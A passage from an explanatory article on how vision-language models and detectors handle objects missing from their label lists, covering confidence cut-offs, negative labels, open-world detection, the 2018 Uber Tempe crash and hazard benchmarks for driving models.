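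If the list for the deer photograph also included "horse", with a score of 0.27, and "goat", with a score of 0.26, the probability of "dog" would drop to 42%. A confident wrong answer is therefore most likely when the list is short and the things on it are very different from each other.

A model can be well calibrated on listed objects and still be overconfident on unlisted ones. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model labels 80 photographs of listed objects with 90% confidence and gets 72 right, which is perfect calibration. If it also labels 20 photographs of unlisted objects with 90% confidence, all 20 labels are wrong, and its accuracy across the 100 photographs is only 72%. A calibration test that uses only listed objects can't reveal this overconfidence.

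### Testing with the right answer removed

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. It argues that models trained on internet-scale data still have trouble with unknown objects, contrary to what some people had assumed, because the limit has moved from the training set to the query set.

The researchers tested every image twice. In the first test, the query set contained all of the dataset's categories, and they recorded the model's correct answers and the model's confidence in them. In the second, they removed every category that the image's labels mentioned, so any answer was an open-set error. They then checked whether a confidence threshold could separate the correct answers in the first test from the errors in the second.

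Six classifiers were tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. CLIP gave 31,023 correct answers in the first test and, inevitably, 50,000 wrong ones in the second. One measure of how well a cut-off works is precision at 95% recall. The cut-off is set low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, and the measure is the share of all kept answers that are correct. With the best confidence measure for each classifier, this share ranged from 46.2% to 58.4%, so about half of the kept answers were open-set errors.

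Recall at 95% precision is the share of correct answers that remain after applying a cut-off that lets through only one error for every 19 correct answers. No classifier kept more than 11.1% of its correct answers. CLIP kept 3.4%, or roughly 1,050 of 31,023.

### What follows from the design of the test

The researchers removed the right answer for every image, gave the classifiers no way to decline, and set no minimum score for an answer, so each classifier was bound to make 50,000 errors. We therefore can't learn anything about the models from those errors.

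The precision figures also depend on the mix of images, because the test has as many unlisted cases as listed ones. The share of unlisted cases that pass the lenient cut-off is a more useful measure. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 69% for CLIP and 53% for LanguageBind, the best of the six. If only one photograph in ten showed something unlisted, CLIP's precision at the same cut-off would be about 88% instead of 46%, but CLIP would still give a listed name to more than two-thirds of the unlisted objects.

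ImageNet also makes the test harder because it has many closely related categories, including dozens of dog breeds. When the researchers remove the right breed from the list, others that look almost the same remain. Naming one of them counts as an open-set error, although confusing two terriers is a much smaller mistake than calling a deer a dog.

Miller and colleagues report that confidence is less reliable for detecting open-set errors than ordinary mistakes, where the right name was on the list but the model chose another. For CLIP, precision at 95% recall was 46.2% with open-set errors and 68.5% with ordinary mistakes. However, CLIP made only 18,977 ordinary mistakes, so there were fewer errors to filter out. The chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error does not depend on the number of errors. For CLIP, this chance was 79.7% with open-set errors and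 80.7% with ordinary mistakes. The difference was also small for most of the other classifiers, so the main problem seems to be the number of open-set errors rather than an unusual level of confidence in each one.

### A million errors on five thousand photographs

The seven detectors' results were more striking on 4,952 photographs from COCO. Most of these detectors date from 2021 to 2023. The VLDet in this table predates the 2026 detector of the same name.

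| Detector | Open-set errors | Errors per image | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 112,923 | 23 | 21.9% | 48.5% |
| OVR-CNN | 190,146 | 38 | 13.0% | 42.9% |
| RegionCLIP | 493,940 | 100 | 9.9% | 39.4% |
| Detic | 495,200 | 100 | 8.1% | 42.2% |
| CORA | 495,200 | 100 | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| ViLD | 1,485,600 | 300 | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| OV-DETR | 1,485,600 | 300 | 5.9% | 47.3% |

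The largest counts reflect the detectors' settings. Four of the detectors make exactly 100 or 300 errors per image, which suggests that they return a fixed number of boxes unless the user sets a minimum score. Every box counts as an error in this test, including duplicates and boxes around a patch of grass. Miller and colleagues warn against judging a detector by its count alone, since errors with very low confidence are easy to discard.

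A cut-off that keeps 95% of a detector's correct boxes also keeps about 10 wrong ones per image for VLDet and about 48 for OV-DETR. With the strict cut-off, VLDet makes only about one open-set error in 13 images but loses more than half of its correct boxes. Detectors did better than classifiers at the strict cut-off. The classifiers were often very confident about unlisted objects, while the detectors' main weakness was low confidence in correct boxes.

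All but one of these detectors already had a way to reject a region, usually an all-zero background embedding or, in ViLD's case, the word "background". Detection accuracy didn't predict how well a detector separated correct boxes from errors either. ViLD had the highest average precision on the ordinary test (46.4) but the worst overall separation. Among classifiers, by contrast, the more accurate ones tended to separate the two better.

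### Cut-offs on similarity, softmax or entropy

The simplest remedy is to answer "unknown" whenever a confidence score falls below a cut-off. Miller and colleagues compared three scores, where c(i) is the image's similarity to name i and p(i) is the probability after softmax:

similarity score = max over i of c(i)

softmax score = max over i of p(i)

entropy score = Σ over i of p(i) · log p(i)

The entropy score is 0 when one name gets all the probability, and it becomes more negative as the probability spreads over more names. The deer photograph scores −0.04, close to the maximum, when only "dog" and "bicycle" are on the list. Adding "horse" and "goat" lowers the score to −1.03.

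This table shows precision at 95% recall on ImageNet. The first column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the precision if the user keeps every answer:

| Classifier | No cut-off | Similarity | Softmax | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.3% | 42.5% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| ALIGN | 39.5% | 44.8% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| CoCa | 38.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 46.8% |
| ImageBind | 43.4% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
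| LanguageBind | 44.0% | 52.8% | 54.7% | 58.4% |

The cut-offs help, but not much. Raw similarity worked worst for all five, even though softmax discards the information that no name fits well. Similarity probably varies too much for reasons other than how well the name fits. A blurred photograph of a dog may have a similarity of only 0.26 with "dog", less than the deer's 0.27, so no cut-off on similarity can accept the dog and reject the deer. Softmax and entropy also benefited from a list of 999 names, because an unlisted animal usually resembles several of them and the probability spreads out. This may not happen with a list of two names.

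SigLIP scores each name separately, so comparing it with a softmax model tests whether softmax causes the problem. SigLIP's precision at 95% recall was 52.1%, while ImageBind, which was about as accurate on the ordinary test, reached 52.8% with its softmax score. Removing the forced choice therefore did not help by itself. SigLIP can give every name a low score, but its training on web captions did not make it do so reliably for an object that resembles a listed one.

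Maximum concept matching (MCM), a 2022 method for spotting images outside a list of categories, also takes the largest softmax probability, with an adjustable scale s:

MCM score = max over i of e^(s·c(i)) / Σ over j of e^(s·c(j))

Reducing the scale s from 100 to 10 lowers the deer's score for "dog" on the two-name list from 99.3% to 62%. This doesn't help with only two names, because the scores of real dogs drop too and the photographs stay in the same order. With a longer list, a smaller scale can change the order because it gives more weight to the many names that fit poorly.

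### Newer models and a fixed cut-off

Reruns of this test with newer models are hard to find. The closest recent evidence is in *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similarity cut-off to 37 models released between 2021 and 2025. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) Its benchmark has 560 phrases for things that may be hard for models, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones.

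They first calibrated a separate cut-off for each model on 2,000 ordinary images, such as handwritten digits and pets. They computed each image's highest similarity to any phrase in the benchmark and set the cut-off so that about 95% of these values fell below it. They then counted a benchmark image as recognised only if its similarity to its own phrase exceeded the cut-off.

The best model recognised 79.8% of the 30,752 images in the full set and 59.6% of the 14,285 in a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average was 41.1% for models from 2023, 51.4% for those from 2024 and 52.4% for those from 2025. On the full set, the average fell slightly from 2024 to 2025. A cut-off strict enough to keep out most unrelated images therefore rejects many correct matches, and newer models have not clearly fixed this.

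The percentages may be too pessimistic. Luo and colleagues chose the harder subset by keeping images that an OpenAI CLIP model matched poorly to their phrases. Some of those images are hard, but others may be wrong search results, which a good model should reject. An image generator produced about half of the full set.

### Why listing every noun does not work

Listing every noun in the dictionary to avoid missing a word may make a classifier worse. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by adding names from WordNet to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, choosing names that were related to the existing categories, but not too closely. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate on the ordinary test and worse at separating correct answers from open-set errors.

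Adding names to the list can only lower accuracy on images whose right name was already there. The model answers correctly if the right name scores higher than all the others. An added name can outscore it, but can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose the right name outscores any given extra name 99.99% of the time. If these comparisons were independent, it would outscore all of 10,000 extra names only 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37% of the time. They aren't independent, since "deer" will outscore nearly all unrelated nouns when a photograph clearly shows a deer, but accuracy still falls as names are added.

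Long lists also contain synonyms and near-synonyms. If "sofa" and "couch" both score 0.30, each gets at most half of the probability, so a cut-off on the softmax score may reject a sofa that the model has recognised correctly.

The experiment measures only the harm a longer list does, because the added names were not the labels of any test image and so could never be right. In real use, adding "deer" helps with every photograph of a deer, and whether a longer list helps overall depends on how often the objects it adds appear. No list could be complete. *Vocabulary-free Image Classification* (Conti, Fini and colleagues, 2023) reports that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, contains close to four million English concepts. That is about 200 times the number of categories in ImageNet-21K.

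### Names that stand for "none of these"

Extra names are more useful if the model doesn't have to choose the right one. Software can add words such as "antler", "soup" and "lighthouse" to the list and treat any match with them as "unknown". A deer that matches "antler" is then correctly counted as unknown, even though "antler" is not the animal's name.

NegLabel, from 2024, works this way. It picks negative labels that differ in meaning from the listed names, and measures the share of the probability that goes to the listed ones:

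NegLabel score = Σ over listed names of e^(s·c) / ( Σ over listed names of e^(s·c) + Σ over negative labels of e^(s·c) )

Suppose the deer photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "antler" and, as before, 0.27 to "dog" and 0.22 to "bicycle". With s = 100, the score is (0.368 + 0.002) / (0.368 + 0.002 + 1) = 27%, so a cut-off of 50% rejects the photograph. A photograph of a dog with similarities of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to "antler" scores above 99.9%. The method depends on having a negative label that fits the unknown object better than the listed names do.

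CLIPN (2023) trains an additional text encoder for prompts with "no", so that the model can compare "a photo of a dog" with "a photo of no dog". An ordinary CLIP encoder can't do this because it mostly ignores negation. *QueryAdapter*, a 2025 method for adapting a model to a user's request, takes its negative classes from the scene by captioning all the objects in the training data and using the most common names.

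Miller and colleagues tried the cheapest version, with meaningless strings such as "braxl" as negative labels. These are the results with 2,500 of them:

| Classifier | Open-set errors before | Open-set errors after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50,000 | 35,092 | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| SigLIP | 50,000 | 26,110 | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| ImageBind | 50,000 | 22,872 | 76.8% | 68.4% |
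| LanguageBind | 50,000 | 21,230 | 78.5% | 69.1% |

A plausible explanation is that a picture with no good match has similar, fairly low similarity scores with everything, so one of the 2,500 strings is likely to score highest by chance. The same happens to listed objects that the model recognises only weakly. The strings removed 27,128 of ImageBind's errors, but also 4,226 of its correct answers.

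Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common unlisted objects are. They made up half of the test cases. If they made up less than about 13%, the strings would remove more correct answers than errors, assuming the same rates. A user might still accept this where a wrong name is dangerous and "unknown" only means that somebody has to look.

The falling counts overstate how much the strings helped CLIP and ALIGN. The strings mostly removed low-confidence errors, which an ordinary confidence cut-off would have caught. CLIP's precision at 95% recall rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%, while ImageBind's rose from 52.8% to 66.1%. Some strings worked far better than others (with ImageBind, "awy" was among the best), and nobody has explained why.

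The researchers also skipped the text encoder and drew random embeddings with the same average and spread as those of the listed names. For LanguageBind, 2,500 of these random embeddings removed fewer than 1,000 errors. For SigLIP, they removed all but 2,258 errors, but accuracy fell to 21.1%.

Detectors responded even less predictably. With 100 random words, OV-DETR's errors fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118, and its average precision on the ordinary test fell only from 43.0 to 40.1. ViLD's errors fell by about a quarter, but its precision at 95% recall dropped from 7.5% to 2.7%. With 100 random embeddings, Detic made no open-set errors, but it correctly detected only 371 objects instead of 14,670. Anyone who uses negative labels would have to test them on the detector they plan to use.

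### A detector with a label for the unknown

A detector should draw a box around an unknown object as well as reject wrong names for it. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, distinguish two ways in which an open-vocabulary detector fails. It mislabels objects that resemble a listed category, for example calling a deer a "dog", and it draws no box around objects that resemble none of the listed categories, such as a sofa in the road.

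Their method adds two parts to an existing detector, YOLO-World, whose weights stay fixed. One finds objects like the sofa. A user could simply add the word "object" to the list, but "object" also fits dogs and bicycles. Li and colleagues therefore subtract what the known categories have in common:

w(unknown) = w("object") − α · m / |m|

Here m is the average of the known categories' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and α sets how much to subtract.

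In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, m / |m| is (1, 0), "object" is (0.8, 0.6) and α is 0.5, so w(unknown) is (0.3, 0.6). A dog at (1, 0) and a sofa at (0.28, 0.96) both have a similarity of 0.80 with "object". The dog's similarity with w(unknown) is 0.45, and the sofa's is 0.98. The formula needs no pictures of unknown objects, and the software can recalculate the vector whenever somebody adds a category.

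The other part catches the deer. For each known category, a small network learns to place examples of that category close to a fixed point, called an anchor, and everything else further away. If z(i) is a region's position in the space for category i and μ(i) is that category's anchor, the region gets this score:

unfamiliarity = −max over i of μ(i) · z(i)

If YOLO-World matches a region to "dog" but the region's unfamiliarity is high, the system changes the label to "unknown". When a person later supplies labelled examples of deer, the system trains an embedding and an anchor for "deer" and leaves the ones for older categories unchanged.

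Li and colleagues tested this on a general benchmark that combines COCO with another photo collection, and on one they built from nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes. They compared it with YOLO-World using the known names plus "object". These are the results for the first stage, in which the fewest categories are known:

| Benchmark | Detector | Unknown objects found | Open-set errors | AP on known categories |
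|---|---|---|---|---|
| general | YOLO-World | 16.6% | 9,070 | 71.9 |
| general | with both additions | 73.5% | 1,038 | 72.1 |
| street scenes | YOLO-World | 2.1% | 12,316 | 21.8 |
| street scenes | with both additions | 45.5% | 1,724 | 28.1 |

On street scenes, the system without the anchors found 24.5% of the unknown objects but made 18,241 open-set errors, more than YOLO-World. With the anchors and the plain word "object", it found 28.8% and made 1,653 errors. It also kept its open vocabulary, with the same AP on LVIS as unmodified YOLO-World (35.7).

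The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it learned its embeddings of the known categories from labelled boxes, while YOLO-World received only the category names. The share of unknown objects found also doesn't account for false alarms, so a detector could raise it by drawing "unknown" boxes around shadows and walls. The "unknown" objects belong to categories that annotators had labelled and the researchers then withheld, and the original vision-language training may well have included many of these categories. Even so, the system missed more than half of the unknown objects in street scenes.

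Another detector on the same benchmark, EO-OWOD, had the opposite problem. It made only 223 open-set errors, partly because it hardly reacted to unknown objects, and it found just 1.4% of them. A low error count is a good sign only when the detector also finds the unknown objects.

Papers differ in what they mean by "open-set". *VL-SAM-V2* (2025), for example, uses the term for detectors that look for categories on a list given by people, which most other papers call open-vocabulary detection.

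### Naming objects without a list

A model that writes its own answer needs no query set. Conti and colleagues call the task vocabulary-free image classification, and their 2023 method, CaSED, builds a new list for every image:

1. CLIP finds the captions in a large database that best match the image. For a deer, these might be "a deer in the mist" and "red deer stag".
2. Software extracts candidate names from the captions, here perhaps "deer", "stag" and "mist".
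3. CLIP compares each candidate with the image, and also with the average embedding of the captions. CaSED turns each set of similarities into probabilities, takes a weighted average of the two and returns the candidate with the highest score.

A preliminary experiment on ten datasets supported the use of captions. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the ten best captions for each image and checked which of the dataset's category names was closest to that average. The closest name was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for captions written by BLIP-2, a model that generates text from images. CLIP was correct 67.2% of the time when given the list of names.

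CaSED's vocabulary is still limited to what the captions in its database mention. *Seeing the Undefined* (2024) criticises the approach as essentially a larger set of labels. In a talk on CaSED, Conti, Fini and colleagues (2023) listed the database's gaps and biases among the method's limitations. If no caption mentions deer, the candidates for a photo of one might be "dog", "field" and "fence", and softmax will again give one of them the highest probability.

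Multimodal language models can name objects without a database. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on ten datasets with the question "What type of object is in this image?" Free answers are hard to grade because "couch" is a correct answer for "sofa", so the paper uses several measures. One checks whether the answer contains the exact category name, and another uses the language model Llama to check whether the answer fits the category.

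On common objects and places, 46.4% of the best model's answers contained the exact category name, and Llama accepted 78.7% of all its answers as correct. The same figures for CaSED were 24.5% and 46.3%. On textures, actions and satellite images, Llama accepted at most 46.8% of the answers, nearly 15 points below the score of a model that was given the list of category names.

For car and aircraft models, 12 of the 13 systems gave the exact name at most 2.3% of the time. Yet Llama accepted 76.7% of the answers from one system that never gave an exact name, probably because that system gave correct but general answers such as "car". *Fine-R1* (2026) reports a similar weakness in seven general models. Their answers for kinds of aircraft, birds, cars, dogs, flowers and pets contained the exact name only 8% to 14% of the time on average.

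General answers can be useful for unfamiliar objects. If a model can't identify a species of deer, "animal" is a much better answer than "dog". A model choosing from a fixed list can answer "animal" only if that word is on the list. But models that named objects freely also gave specific wrong answers, and these tests did not measure whether users could spot these errors from the models' confidence. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger current models may do better.

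Letting a model name objects freely, instead of choosing from a list, doesn't help with objects it never mentions. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a system in which one model names what is in the picture and another outlines it. If the first model doesn't name a deer in the picture, the second has no label to use to find it.

Software that has to act on a free answer also tends to need it matched to a list of categories. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared models' free answers with their choices from a list of ImageNet's categories. They matched each free answer to the category with the most similar text embedding. By ImageNet's labels, LLaVA-OneVision was right 62.0% of the time when answering freely and 43.4% when given the list. InternVL3.5 was right 59.2% of the time when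 answering freely and 64.1% with the list.

LLaVA-OneVision struggled partly because it sometimes gave names that were not on the list. Its score with the list rose to 52.7% when Kisel and colleagues also matched those answers to the nearest category. This matching is reasonable on ImageNet, where every picture belongs to a listed category. But if the list were "dog, bicycle" and a model correctly answered "deer", matching would change the answer to "dog".

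*Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) describes a system for detecting and tracking objects. To avoid matching unlisted objects to the wrong category, its evaluation adds names for objects that the dataset doesn't label. If a free-form answer is closest to one of these added names, the researchers leave the detection out of the score. In use, software could treat such answers as "unknown" and pass the original word to a person, who would then read "deer" instead of "dog".

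## Unfamiliar objects in driving and robotics

In a vehicle or robot, a recognition error can cause a wrong movement. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the SUV's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

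### What each new label did to the predicted path

Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It had four labels for the objects it detected: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

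Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's label changed many times:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
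| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, and a continuous record of her positions would have shown this. But each time the software changed her label, it started a new record from a single position. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software still assumed she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

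The lost seconds made stopping much harder. A vehicle travelling at speed v must decelerate at v² / 2d or more to stop within a distance d. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it needed 400 / 148 = 2.7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted a collision, roughly 22 metres were left and the SUV needed more than 8 m/s², which exceeded the 7 m/s² limit Uber had set on the software's braking.

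When a hazard required harder braking than the software's limit allowed, the software waited one second before acting. This gave it time to check the hazard and gave the driver time to take over, but it did not alert the driver. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limit, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

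The labels were only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had removed the second person from its test vehicles about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the recordings of its drivers. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her system.

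### Whether an open vocabulary would have helped

Uber's software had a closed vocabulary, but it included "pedestrian", so a missing word did not cause the crash. An open-vocabulary model could have used the phrase "person pushing a bicycle", which fits Herzberg better than any of the four labels. The label might then have changed less often, but this is far from certain because most of the labels in the table came from lidar data, and most open-vocabulary models work with camera images.

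More labels could also have made the problem worse. If the label had alternated between "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "person pushing a bicycle", all of them reasonable, the software would still have lost her earlier positions each time it changed. Each new label would also have needed a goal, or the software would have had to treat it like "other". Even "pedestrian" had no goal away from a crosswalk, so the software could predict a crossing there only from the person's measured movement, and only while the label stayed the same.

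After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake to soften an impact. None of these changes requires an open vocabulary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through the newer software and found that it would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is Uber's own result, and because the new version contained other changes too, we can't tell which mattered most.

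### Missed, misnamed and imaginary objects

If a detector misses an object, the vehicle does not react to it. If the detector misnames the object, the result depends on how the software uses the name. Calling a deer a "dog" hardly matters if the vehicle brakes for both, but calling a concrete block a "plastic bag" could be fatal. A false detection, such as a shadow labelled "pedestrian", makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Uber's system detected Herzberg in good time but misclassified her, and a precaution against false detections then delayed braking.

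A vehicle that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. *Don't double it* (2026), which deals with road users hidden from view, warns that too much caution can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make a self-driving vehicle dangerously unpredictable. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The NTSB's figures don't show how many of those 25 followed an unnecessary stop.

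A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let p be the chance that an object is a real hazard, C the cost of a collision and S the cost of an unnecessary stop. If braking always prevents the collision, the expected costs are:

driving on: p · C

braking: (1 − p) · S

Braking results in less expected harm when p is greater than S / (C + S), where p is the probability of a collision if the vehicle doesn't brake, C is the harm from a collision, and S is the harm from an unnecessary stop. If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. If braking prevents only half of the collisions, the threshold rises to about 0.2%.

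With such a low threshold, small errors in confidence matter a great deal. Suppose a detector labels an object "plastic bag" with 99.95% confidence, and the vehicle treats the remaining 0.05% as the chance that the object is solid, so it drives on. If one in 50 of the unlisted objects that get this score is solid, the true chance is 2%, which is 20 times the threshold. Driving on then has the same expected harm as 20 unnecessary stops. Softmax easily produces such scores for unlisted objects, as when the deer was labelled "dog" with 99.3% confidence.

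Overestimating the danger is also a problem, because a detector that gives every shadow a 0.2% chance of being a person would make the vehicle stop at every shadow. The vehicle can instead slow down a little and check again, which is less disruptive than a full stop and makes a later stop easier.

### Tests on rare road objects

Ordinary driving datasets have labels for only a few common categories. To test models on rarer ones, *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes 2,000 scenes from five such datasets and adds boxes around 6,597 objects that the original annotators had left out. These and the common objects fall into 206 categories. The rare objects include open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires.

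These are the average recall scores, the share of objects found, for scenes from one of the datasets, nuScenes. "Common" means that the category has labels in nuScenes' own training data:

| Detector | Common categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR, fixed labels | 45.4% | 0% |
| OWLv2 | 21.4% | 4.7% |
| Grounding DINO | 20.5% | 4.2% |
| YOLO-World v2 | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| GenerateU, writes its own names | 12.7% | 7.2% |
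| Co-DETR and YOLO-World v2 combined | 46.7% | 10.1% |

The open-vocabulary detectors found some objects that the fixed-label detector could not name, but missed or misnamed about 90% or more of such objects. They also found far fewer common objects than the fixed-label detector did. Combining both kinds of detector kept most of the advantages of each.

The low scores for rare objects are partly due to the search terms. Xia and colleagues gave the open-vocabulary detectors the names of the common categories, plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". The list did not include "cement block", so the test measures how well these detectors work without the right word, not whether they could find a cement block if given its name. However, GenerateU needs no list, and it did no better than YOLO-World.

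The scoring also treats a misnamed object like a missed one. A detection counts only if the box fits and the name is very close in meaning to the right one, as measured by CLIP. A detector that put a box around the cement block and called it an "object that affects traffic" would probably get no credit, although that might be enough for a vehicle to brake. The open-world detectors also made many false detections, often putting boxes around things irrelevant to driving, such as the sky, or around several parts of the same object.

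Other tests focus more on danger than on object names. *COOOL* (2024) is a set of 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. The annotations also record how the human driver reacted, according to *2COOOL* (2025), a follow-up workshop. Researchers can therefore check whether a system responds to the things that made people brake, whatever label it gives them.

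### Avoiding what a vehicle cannot name

A vehicle can avoid a sofa in the road without recognising it, because lidar and other distance sensors can detect that something solid is in the way. Many systems store this information in an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the vehicle into cells and records the estimated probability that each one is occupied.

Suppose a grid cell starts with even odds of being occupied, and each scan that records a laser reflection from it triples those odds. After three such scans the odds are 27 to 1, or about 96%. The calculation is the same for a sofa, a deer or a person with a bicycle. If the object moves between scans, the software can also estimate its speed and direction from the change in occupied cells, without identifying it.

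The Tempe crash gives this argument some support. Uber's software could already register an unidentified object as "other", but it did not use the object's past movement. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions whatever its label, which is a small step towards class-agnostic tracking.

Some of the approach's limits come from the sensors. Xia and colleagues found that lidar alone cannot detect cables or nails lying close to the road surface, so they used camera images to find the objects for their test. A system that looks for things sticking up from the road may overlook an open manhole. It can also mistake smoke or plastic bags for obstacles if they reflect enough laser light.

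Naming an object also helps to predict what it will do next. A deer beside the road may jump out, while a sofa will stay where it is. Xia and colleagues argue that a vehicle needs an accurate description of an object to judge whether it is safe to hit and whether it might suddenly move. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) combines labels, which improve predictions for vehicles, with an occupancy grid, which covers other moving things. It still describes unclassified objects in unfamiliar surroundings as a significant challenge.

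Methods for detecting unexpected objects in lidar data have performed poorly so far. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a dataset of such objects, including buckets, chairs and surfboards, and found a large gap between anomaly detection in images and in lidar data. According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a standard baseline that compares the predictions of several networks had an object-level recall of only 17.7% on this dataset, though better results are possible.

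*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) added a detector for unknown objects to a system that predicts which cells are occupied and by what. The detector ranked unknown objects above known ones 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures understate what a vehicle could avoid. The tests require a system to separate unexpected objects from expected ones, so classifying a chair as part of a parked car counts as a failure. A vehicle that brakes for anything solid in its lane would still avoid the chair. Classifying the chair as part of the road is a more serious error.

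### Models that turn images into movements

In the systems described so far, separate parts of the software recognise objects and plan movements. A vision-language-action model does both. Engineers build one by further training a vision-language model to produce movements, such as the next position of a robot arm or the path of a car. An early example is RT-2, a 2023 model intended to apply knowledge from the web to robot control. If a model has learned from the web what a toy dinosaur looks like, a robot might be able to pick one up even if its training demonstrations never included one.

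Developers have since applied the idea to driving. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models react to hazards, using four vision-language-action models and two related ones built on video generators. The researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at a point the vehicle would reach within 0.5 to 2 seconds. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any change in the planned path came from the object.

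For four of the six models, inserting a pedestrian almost never raised the share of safe plans by more than one percentage point, compared with the plans they made without seeing the pedestrian. The two Alpamayo models did better, but even in the best result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 planned an unsafe path 62% of the time.

Before planning a path, the Alpamayo models write a short explanation. When a pedestrian appeared, this explanation nearly always changed to an instruction to slow down or stop that mentioned the pedestrian, but in most cases the planned path still did not slow down enough. This suggests that recognition was not the main problem, at least for pedestrians. Even when Theodoridis and colleagues inserted an instruction to stop immediately, both models hit the object in most scenes. For stationary cars, however, the explanations described the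 car as stationary in at most a third of cases.

More training on ordinary driving seems to have made the reactions weaker. ReCogDrive, another of the models, went through three training stages, and its score on an ordinary driving test rose from 84.1 to 90.8. Over the same stages, at low speeds, the improvement in safe plans when it could see a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 3.3. Emergencies are rare in ordinary driving data, so a model can score well without learning to brake hard. (The first two stages also used different methods to produce the path, which may explain part of the drop.)

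The researchers then taught ReCogDrive to brake. They started from its second training stage and created thousands of scenes with an object in the way. For each one, they calculated a path that stops one metre short of the object, using the formula above and a maximum of 8 m/s². To keep the model from braking for every inserted object, they added an equal number of scenes with the same objects off to the side, and an equal number of unedited scenes. They changed only the part of the model that produces the path.

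After this short training, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before. For animals, which were not in the new training scenes, the gain was 28.1 points, up from 0.1. The share of safe plans also rose from 6.8% to 54.2% in a test that used unedited pictures of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the recorded speed of the model's own vehicle. The model rarely slowed unnecessarily. It planned to travel at least 20% less far than before in only 0.9% of the original scenes.

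Like food in the SAM 3 experiment, animals were probably missing only from the later training, so the result shows that a model can apply a new behaviour to other things it already recognises. It's less clear how a model would handle an object that is rare in pre-training. The test also scores a single four-second plan, so it doesn't measure any correction a vehicle might make a moment later. Theodoridis and colleagues mention another 2026 benchmark, Fail2Drive, in which models drive simulated routes with and without changes such as unfamiliar obstacles. Performance also dropped consistently on the changed routes.

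### Memorised robot tasks

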